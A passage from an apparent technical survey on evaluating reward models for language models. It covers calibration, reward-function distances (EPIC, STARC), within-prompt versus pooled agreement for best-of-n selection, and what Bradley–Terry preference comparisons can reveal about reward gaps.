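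To test calibration, Peng and colleagues took response pairs from a benchmark called RM-Bench and used half of them to fit a factor and an offset that convert score differences into probabilities. On the other half, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. Since the fitting corrects the overall scale, a low ECE here means that accuracy rises with the score difference at about the right rate. Developers can therefore use score differences to select pairs that the model is more likely to rank correctly. When they kept only the pairs with a score difference above 0.2, about half of the total, Peng and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 87%.

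*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with probabilities, one for each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. A variant of the training adds labels of good, normal or bad and pushes each response's ratings into the matching third of the scale.

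| Model (32 billion parameters) | ECE on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, the starting language model | 26.72% |
| Trained on preferences | 10.62% |
| Trained on preferences and quality labels | 5.18% |

These figures measure calibration on the three quality levels rather than on pairs. They show, for example, whether responses given an 80% probability of being good are good 80% of the time. The variant trained with quality labels was better calibrated, but it had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of label that the test used. Its accuracy on ordinary RewardBench pairs was 88.9%, slightly lower than the 91.3% of the version trained without quality labels.

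Best-of-n selects the best of several responses, so it needs more than the winner of each pair. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, prove that a model can have calibrated probabilities for every pair and still have wrong probabilities for whole rankings. In one of their examples, three items are equally likely to appear in any order. A model gives the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. Every pairwise probability is correctly 1/2, but the model gives item 2 a 1/6 chance of coming first, and the true chance is 1/3.

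Thies and colleagues then measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where one of four responses is right. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, to convert the four scores into each response's probability of being the best. Reward models with a lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy. A low ECE doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a reward model that gave all four responses the same score would predict 25% for each and be perfectly calibrated. The link was strongest for safety prompts and for prompts that test whether a response stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in these last two categories because a small slip can make a response completely wrong.

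### Calibration as a quantile

Some researchers use the word "calibration" for a procedure that removes cardinal information. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define a response's calibrated reward as the probability that it scores higher than a random response from the starting policy to the same prompt, with ties counted as half. This is the response's quantile. (In *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), calibration has yet another meaning, shifting one language model's scores until its win rate matches human votes.)

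The quantile keeps the order of the scores but discards the distances between them. Balashankar and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the quantile unchanged. If the starting policy is equally likely to give the dangerous, adequate and excellent responses, their quantiles are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which puts the adequate response halfway between the other two. These quantiles are the same for the ground-truth rewards of 0, 9 and 10 and for the misleading scores of 9, 9.5 and 10.

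The new distances reflect how common each response is. If the starting policy gives the dangerous response 1% of the time, the adequate one 49% and the excellent one 50%, their quantiles become 0.005, 0.255 and 0.75. The adequate response is now only a third of the way from the dangerous one to the excellent one, even though people's opinions of it haven't changed.

The procedure suits developers who want a high win rate, because a policy's average quantile equals the share of comparisons it wins against the starting policy. The researchers estimated quantiles from 100 sampled responses per prompt. Their error bound implies a 95% probability that all the estimates for a given prompt are within 0.14 of the true quantiles.

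They also report that reward models are typically miscalibrated, after finding that scores for 100 responses to each of 10 prompts did not increase linearly with rank. That finding is irrelevant to ECE, because a reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still have unevenly spaced scores. The scores should be unevenly spaced if the responses differ unevenly in quality.

### Distances between whole reward functions

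Before RLHF became common for language models, researchers looked for ways to compare reward functions without training a policy on each. Training is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. If a user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third, the policy picks A, as the user would. But if A is unavailable, the policy picks C, even though the user prefers B.

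Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) is a measure for tasks with many steps, where each action moves the system from one state to another and earns a reward. Some differences between reward functions, such as scale and potential shaping, never change which policy is best. Potential shaping adds a bonus for reaching a state and subtracts it again on leaving. Over a whole run these amounts cancel out, except for a term that depends on the starting state.

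EPIC first removes potential shaping by subtracting suitable averages, then calculates a distance from the Pearson correlation of what remains:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.32 for a correlation of 0.8, and 1 for exact opposites. When each episode is a single prompt and response, the subtraction removes each prompt's average score. EPIC is therefore unaffected by adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores or multiplying every score by the same positive factor, the same changes that preserve the ranking of policies by average reward.

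Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees a small regret for a policy that is optimal under the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the ground-truth reward, and γ is the weight on future steps, which is zero for a single response. K is the maximum ratio of a step's probability under the optimal policies to its probability in the test data. For language models, K can be so large that the bound guarantees very little. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and if that response makes up a millionth of the test data for its prompt, K is at least a million.

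But broader test data can include inputs far from a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out this problem with EPIC.

A second family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), offers stronger guarantees. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with plain squared distance. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing the ranking of policies, and a tiny reward function is close to its negative even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. STARC removes potential shaping and any reallocation of reward between possible next states that leaves each action's expected reward unchanged. It then divides each function by its size and measures the distance between the results.

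The upper bound on regret covers any pair of policies, not only optimal ones. There is also a lower bound, so a large distance means that some choice between policies would go badly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that without a lower bound, two reward functions could be far apart and still cause little regret. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret, and in their experiments STARC distances could track worst-case regret much more closely. However, STARC requires knowledge of how actions change the state, which is a serious requirement in robotics but a minor one for a single response to a prompt.

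Both distances need a ground-truth reward function to compare against, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within a distance ε of the truth, a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. But showing that the stand-in is that close requires information about the true reward. They also propose comparing learned rewards with one another, because they consider a large cluster of similar ones more likely to be right. This is weak evidence for reward models, because many learn from the same preference data and can share its errors.

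## Does it matter whether agreement is computed within a prompt or across prompts?

Suppose a tester has ground-truth rewards and reward-model scores for several language models' responses to many prompts. Within-prompt agreement compares only responses to the same prompt. Pooled agreement compares all the responses together, regardless of prompt. Model-level agreement averages each language model's rewards and scores over all the prompts, then compares the averages. A reward model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

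Researchers who test translation metrics have used all three. Deutsch and colleagues report that WMT has mostly computed agreement on individual translations within each source passage, but pooled all the translations in 2021. Pairwise accuracy on a reward-model benchmark is a within-prompt measure, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. When testers pool responses across prompts, they are usually correlating scores with numerical ratings.

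### How a pooled correlation splits in two

Any score is the average score for its prompt plus the response's deviation from that average, and ground-truth rewards split the same way. In the pooled covariance, the products of averages and deviations cancel, because the deviations for each prompt add up to zero. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this leaves

pooled covariance = covariance of prompt averages + average covariance within prompts

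Dividing by the standard deviations of the scores and the rewards gives

pooled correlation = √(B₁ × B₂) × r_between + √(W₁ × W₂) × r_within

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the variance in scores and rewards, respectively, that come from differences between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the corresponding shares within prompts. r_between is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and average rewards, and r_within is the correlation between the deviations from those averages.

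In this invented example, a reward model scores four responses to an easy prompt and four to a hard one.

| Response | Easy prompt: reward | Easy prompt: score | Hard prompt: reward | Hard prompt: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Rewards and scores both average 9 on the easy prompt and 1 on the hard one. These averages lie 4 above and 4 below the overall average of 5, so they contribute 16 to the covariance. Within each prompt, the deviations are all 1 or −1 and their products sum to zero, so r_within is zero. The rewards and the scores each have a variance of 16 + 1 = 17, so the pooled correlation is 16/17 = 0.94.

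These scores are useless for best-of-n. On each prompt, responses 1 and 3 tie for the top score, and choosing between them at random gives the same average reward as choosing at random among all four. Pooling across prompts also inflates ordinal measures. The reward model correctly orders every pair of responses to different prompts, so its pooled accuracy is 79% with ties counted as half, although its accuracy within prompts is 50%.

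A pooled correlation can also be far too low. Suppose another reward model's scores equal the rewards minus 8 on the easy prompt and plus 8 on the hard one. It always picks a best response, but its pooled correlation is −0.88. Real reward models may have such offsets because the Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it never directly aligns scores across prompts.

### Selecting the best of four responses

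Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate responses, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (one of them under different instructions) and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels between 0 and 1 and calculated how much of the possible gain over a random choice the judge's picks achieved:

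recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best responses − random picks)

Each term is an average reference label.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 67% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, adjusted for ties | 55.2% |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best response | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

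Choosing at random would find the best response about 25% of the time. The pooled correlation looks better because differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributed √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 of the 0.47. With the same variances and prompt averages, a judge with no within-prompt correlation would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, and a judge with perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

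Landesberg also shows that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ, if rewards and scores are normally distributed and there are no ties. When both are in standard units, a response's expected reward is ρ times its score. The highest of n scores is on average as large as the highest of n rewards, so picking the response with the highest score achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain. The formula predicts 27% recovery for GPT-5, and Landesberg attributes the 6-percentage-point shortfall to ties and departures from the normal model.

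The formula also roughly fits five judges that Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is within about 6 points of recovery for every judge, while the pooled correlation is 11 to 23 points higher than recovery. But the pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery, and the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. In this small sample, a tester could have used the pooled correlation to choose a judge, but not to predict how much that judge would help.

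Differences between prompts affect the pooled correlation less when responses to the same prompt differ widely. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, labelled right or wrong, 70% of the label variance was within prompts. The judge's pooled correlation was 0.38, its within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and its recovery was 30%.

Adjusting the scores can raise the pooled correlation without improving selection. Landesberg used an increasing function to convert the five judges' scores to the scale of the labels. The judges' pooled correlations rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points because the conversion never reversed the order of two responses.

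Within-prompt measures also have a weakness, because they depend on which candidate responses are compared. Landesberg's dataset also had a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including it raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% and the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the other four responses. The task is harder when a developer samples all the candidates from one model. In a pilot that did this with only 24 prompts, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was 2.2%.

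### Comparing responses directly

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which explains many of the ties. Landesberg therefore showed it 7,000 pairs of responses, asked which response in each pair was better, and compared its choices with the scores it gave those responses separately.

| Method (best-of-2) | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

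Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of the pairs whose separate scores had tied but whose labels differed. Accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs whose labels differed slightly to 94.1% on pairs whose labels differed greatly, so the judge was most reliable where a mistake would matter most. However, 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates the recovery figures.

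The improvement did not carry over to a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. Direct comparison also addresses the problem of ties, which are rare for most trained reward models because their scores are decimals.

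### What the reference labels measure

Landesberg took the reference labels from an earlier project without recalculating them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Its labels came from GPT-5 rather than human votes, and it lists the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg later names as the judge. If both descriptions are right, the main test compared GPT-5's scores with other GPT-5 scores, and a correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low.

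The results are therefore poor evidence of how well any judge agrees with people. GPT-5.2's large lead over the other judges may be partly due to its similarity to the model that produced the labels. The formula for splitting a correlation holds for any labels, but human labels could give a larger or smaller gap between the pooled and within-prompt figures. Landesberg also tested only selection with a fixed judge and trained no policy, so the consequences for RLHF are inferred.

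### Ranking whole models

A reward model that is unreliable on single prompts can still rank language models well, because averaging over many prompts reduces random error. Suppose one language model's responses are better than another's by 0.1 on every prompt, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. On a single prompt, it scores the better model's response higher 53% of the time. When scores are averaged over 1,000 prompts, the better model's average is higher 99% of the time. Errors that shift every score on a prompt by the same amount cancel if both models answer the same prompts.

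Errors that consistently favour one model do not cancel when scores are averaged across prompts. Suppose the better model leads by 0.10 on average, but the reward model gives the worse model an extra 0.15 for its longer answers. The worse model then comes out ahead by 0.05 on average, and adding prompts only makes this wrong result look more certain.

Landesberg and Narayan's experiment shows both effects. They used labels for 5% of the data to convert a judge's scores to the scale of the labels, and the converted averages put 99% of pairs of models in the right order. The average across all their settings was 94%. The test was fairly easy because it included only five models, one of them deliberately unhelpful. But the conversion overestimated the unhelpful model's average label by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it was fitted to another model's responses. An error of that size could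 easily reverse the order of two similar models. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking a small labelled sample from every model being compared.

Machine translation has the longest record of model-level testing. WMT first used Spearman's correlation, which penalised metrics harshly for swapping systems of almost equal quality, and replaced it with Pearson's in 2014. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed how much Pearson's correlation depended on a few unusually bad systems. They removed systems whose human scores were far from the median and recalculated the correlations for WMT's 2019 data. For English–German, this removed two of the 22 systems.

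| Metric (English–German) | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a human translation, gave the outliers low scores but could not rank the other 20 systems. An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is on the other systems. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a very high score, and removing that system changed its correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human scores, because discarding points where the metric and people disagree would hide the metric's mistakes.

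Correlations over a handful of systems were even less stable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 over the top four. A developer choosing among a few strong language models would have just as few data points.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposes accuracy over pairs of systems as an alternative to correlation, which limits the influence of outliers. The paper also calculates accuracy after excluding pairs that human ratings cannot separate. Soft pairwise accuracy keeps those pairs and gives partial credit:

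soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of systems of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

To calculate each p, Thompson and colleagues randomly reassign the two systems' scores on each passage many times and count how often the resulting difference in averages is at least as large as the real one. A p near 0 means the first system is clearly better, a p near 1 means it is clearly worse, and 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable. If p is 0.02 for the human ratings and 0.30 for the metric, the metric gets 0.72 credit, compared with 1 under ordinary accuracy. If the metric's p is 0.60, it ranks the systems in the opposite order to the human ratings and gets 0.42 instead of 0. On WMT data from 2022 and 2023, this measure yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than ordinary accuracy did.

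WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems in 2024. In 2025 it also used within-passage accuracy for individual translations, and the two measures ranked the automatic raters very differently. Lavie and colleagues report that large language models were the best raters of whole systems, but that older, simpler metrics such as YiSi-1 and chrF beat them on individual translations. They call the second result surprising and cannot fully explain it.

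*Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that WMT kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems in 2026 but switched to a cardinal measure for individual translations, the Pearson correlation of differences in score. WMT calculates these differences by screen, presumably meaning among the three translations it planned to show annotators side by side. This measure avoids the problem with pooling because it compares translations of the same passage. According to *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), a 2026 competition for speech translation metrics also uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems, but uses tau-b within each source passage for individual translations.

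### Which level suits which use

For best-of-n, a developer needs within-prompt agreement on candidates from the model that will generate them, and recovery measures the benefit most directly. RLHF also requires score differences within prompts to be on the same scale across prompts. Computing one correlation on the within-prompt differences pooled from all prompts tests this better than averaging a separate correlation for each prompt.

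Pooled agreement matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response in a dataset that scores below a fixed cutoff. A prompt's offset then affects which of its responses are kept.

A developer who wants to compare finished language models needs model-level agreement. Landesberg considers pooled correlation often appropriate for this purpose, but it can mislead here too. For example, the reward model with a pooled correlation of −0.88 would rank any set of models perfectly if they all answered the same two prompts. Ranking models well also doesn't show that a reward model is fit for training a language model. In an experiment with Chatbot Arena votes, model-level rank correlations barely predicted the results of RLHF.

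## Can comparisons alone reveal how much better one response is?

Checking the distances between a reward model's scores requires true distances for comparison, but most preference data record only which response someone chose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these choices are enough in principle to estimate the distances, because people choose less consistently when two responses are closer in quality.

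### From choice rates to distances

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that a person prefers response 1. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. If 73 out of 100 people choose response 1, the odds are 73/27 = 2.7, and the gap in reward is log 2.7 = 0.99, or about 1.

The gaps should also add up, which testers can use to check the model. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then A should lead C by about 2, and about 88% should prefer A to C.

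*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that choices determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect how policies rank, so if the Bradley–Terry model holds, enough repeated choices give a developer all the information needed to compare policies.

Comparisons can reveal how much better one response is because people choose inconsistently. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that choices following the Bradley–Terry model reveal how far apart rewards are, whereas the choices of a judge who never makes a mistake reveal only their order. They warn that the first result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise in the choices and on unlimited data.

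With limited data, large gaps are much harder to estimate than small ones. A change in the observed rate from 73% to 74% adds 0.05 to the estimated gap, but a change from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. If everyone surveyed chooses the same response, the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds the same instability in its error bound for reward models and concludes that developers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

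### What a different noise distribution changes

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an earlier version of this idea in 1927. In his model, a person perceives the value of each response with a normally distributed error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors instead have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors has a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues say the logistic form is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient.

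The gap implied by a preference rate depends on the distribution assumed for the difference between errors. The table shows the gaps for three distributions, each scaled so that a rate of 73% means a gap of 1.

| Preference rate | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Normal (Thurstone) | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 2.96 | 2.68 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 4.62 | 3.80 | 2.13 |
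| 99.9% | 6.94 | 5.04 | 2.17 |

All three distributions give the same order and nearly the same estimates of small gaps. Their estimates differ for large gaps, which matter most for regret.

Data can in principle show which distribution is right, but telling the first two apart takes a lot of data. In the example with A, B and C, the normal distribution predicts that 89% of people will prefer A to C instead of 88%. Even if the other two rates were known exactly, detecting that difference would take about 4,000 choices between A and C.

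### Visible differences and important ones

Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling slip and dangerous medical advice is a problem under any noise distribution. If 99.9% of people reject each one, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same gap of 6.9.

People misclick and lose concentration, which limits how large a gap comparisons can show. If 1% of choices are random, half of those go to the worse response, so no preference rate can exceed 99.5% and no estimated gap can exceed 5.3. All differences obvious enough to reach that ceiling look the same size, so measuring the rates more finely may not separate the spelling slip from the dangerous advice, even if people would deliberately accept the first once in a thousand times and the second once in ten million.

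Choice rates can also understate a difference that is hard to see. If a medical error is so subtle that only 60% of annotators choose the correct answer, the estimated reward gap is 0.4, a small fraction of the gap for the spelling slip. Annotators' choices are effectively noisier on medical prompts, which shrinks the estimated rewards there relative to other prompts and can change which policy ranks first.

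### One label per pair

Estimating a preference rate requires repeated choices between the same two responses, but most datasets record only one. Sun and colleagues contrast the typical reward-model dataset, where each response appears in a single comparison, with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that a choice rate cannot be recovered from one label. That is true of an isolated pair, but a reward model calculates its scores from features of the text, so choices between similar pairs of responses can serve as repeated trials. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a neural network's estimated reward differences approach the true ones over a large part of the input space as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it answers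 the objection about single labels but not the one about importance.

Pooling similar pairs works only if the reward model can distinguish pairs with different gaps. Suppose it can't distinguish two equally common kinds of pair, with preference rates of 95% and 51%. The pooled rate is 73%, which gives an estimated gap of 1 for both kinds. The true gaps are 2.9 and 0.04, which average 1.5.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects reduce several people's labels to a majority vote before training, which discards the rate at which people preferred each response. A pair that splits people 73 to 27 then gets the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1.

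### When people want different things

In practice, developers pool choices from many people, and much of the variation may come from lasting differences between those people rather than from each person sometimes choosing differently. In that case, a preference rate reflects how many people hold a preference as well as how strongly they hold it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including this information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the rest, it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of users prefer a response without the information, so a Bradley–Terry reward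 model scores a response that includes it 1.4 lower than one that doesn't.

If the information were worth only 3 units to the low-income users, its average value would be −0.2. Each user would still vote as before, so the comparison data would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always rank responses correctly by average utility.

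They also prove that the Bradley–Terry reward model instead learns to rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. The result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't reduce the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, for every response y,

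average over responses z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda count of y

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so responses with higher Borda counts always have higher scores.

The Borda count of a response depends on which other responses people compare it with. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

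| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A's score would be 0.41 higher than B's. The reward model can therefore put a pair in the wrong order even when the majority is right. This happens here if the 60% care strongly about getting A and the others have only mild preferences, because A then has the highest average utility and a majority favours the better response in every pair.

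Disagreement does not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. The Pell Grant information does not meet these requirements because opinions about it are much more spread out and lopsided than opinions about ordinary content. Even when the requirements are met, the result guarantees only the order of the responses, not the distances between their scores.

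They also tested reward models on real data in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time. The rate was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments and 25% for one trained on all the data. Pooling the two kinds of judgment changed the order of some responses, but the experiment doesn't show that the Borda count explains the change.

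### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility can be lost in the worst case. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person has their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))). A larger s makes people more likely to choose the response with the higher utility. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

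If the same person compared every pair many times, a developer could recover that person's utilities and choose the best response. But if each person makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, s is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

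The proof describes a population whose choices don't show which response has the highest average utility. Suppose s is 4.6 and 2.3% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses A, while the second chooses against it just over half the time, and the two effects cancel out. Every response wins half its comparisons against every other response, even though A's average utility is 0.023 and that of every other response is 0.0098.

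The results for particular methods are:

| Method | Distortion | Value at s = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | Equals the bound | 2.34 |
| RLHF without a KL limit | Above the bound, at most its square | 2.34 to 5.50 |
| RLHF with a KL limit | Can grow exponentially with s | |
| RLHF with a KL limit and pairs not sampled independently | Can be unlimited | |

Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy. It doesn't assign scores. Without a KL limit, RLHF has a distortion of at least roughly s when s is large, which is about twice the best possible value.

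The exponential result requires most comparisons to involve a response that the starting policy almost never gives, which is unusual. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting policy, which is closer to common practice. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical reward model loses.

The figures also depend on s, which is hard to know. If people would choose the worst response only once in a million times, s is 13.8 and the bound for any method rises to 6.9. Pooled choices reveal less about average utility as the differences in utility grow relative to the noise.

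Asking each person for two comparisons can help, because it shows which preferences tend to occur in the same person. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. But standard RLHF pools the labels without tracking who gave them, and Gölz and colleagues prove that their bound still applies to it no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

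### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons can be insufficient even when the only preferences to satisfy are the developer's own. Every algorithm that uses only ordinal labels, however many it has, will fail to pick the most preferred language model for some combination of preferences and available models.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and model 2 gives the better response to the second. The developer could have either of two preferences:

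| | Model 1's lead on the first prompt | Model 2's lead on the second prompt | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preference | 5 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second preference | 1 | 5 | Model 2 |

Both preferences rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, so they produce identical labels. An algorithm given these labels must make the same choice in both cases, and that choice is wrong under one of the two preferences.

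The theorem assumes noiseless labels, meaning that the better response always wins. If the developer's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a lead of 5 would win 99.3% of the time and one with a lead of 1 would win 73%, so repeated choices would reveal which preference the developer had. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the argument from choice rates, which Whitfill and Slocum answer with separate objections about importance and single labels. However, noise helps only if its form is known. Gölz and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the best policy can be impossible to determine when the rule linking utilities to choices is unknown.

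The proof also depends on having only two models to choose from. A third model that combined model 1's answer to the first prompt with model 2's answer to the second would be best under both preferences, and the labels would be enough to identify it. More generally, if training could make the policy give the top-ranked response to every prompt, the order of responses would be sufficient.

Real training can't do this, because the same parameters determine the responses to every prompt. A KL limit adds another trade-off, since moving further from the starting policy on one prompt leaves less room to move on the others. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 validation examples. It ended higher than it began on 27% of prompts, even though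 the average fell. This is consistent with trade-offs between prompts, but it doesn't prove they were unavoidable, because a different training run might have improved those examples too.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often an algorithm would choose the wrong model or how much worse the results would be. In the example, an algorithm that weighted both prompts equally couldn't choose between the models. Across thousands of prompts, however, large and small improvements may be spread evenly enough for a count of wins to pick the better model. The risk is greatest when a few prompts matter much more than the rest.

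Finally, the theorem covers only comparisons of responses to a single prompt, and other kinds of comparison can reveal more. If the developer said which of the two models they preferred overall, that one answer would settle the choice in the example. A choice between two models is a choice between gambles, and such choices reveal distances even without noise, as the tea and coffee example showed. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a person might need weeks to decide which of two language models they prefer.

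## Can people say reliably how much they prefer one response?

Developers can also ask people how strong a preference is, and have them answer with ratings, labels such as "much better", or sums of money. If the answers are reliable, they would show how much better people consider one response than another, which choices alone leave uncertain. To count as reliable, an annotator's answer should be roughly the same on another day, and different annotators should mean about the same thing by "much better".

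### How to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by chance. Suppose two annotators compare responses from a strong and a weak language model without reading them, and each picks the strong model's response on a random 90% of prompts. They will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts on average.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

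κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

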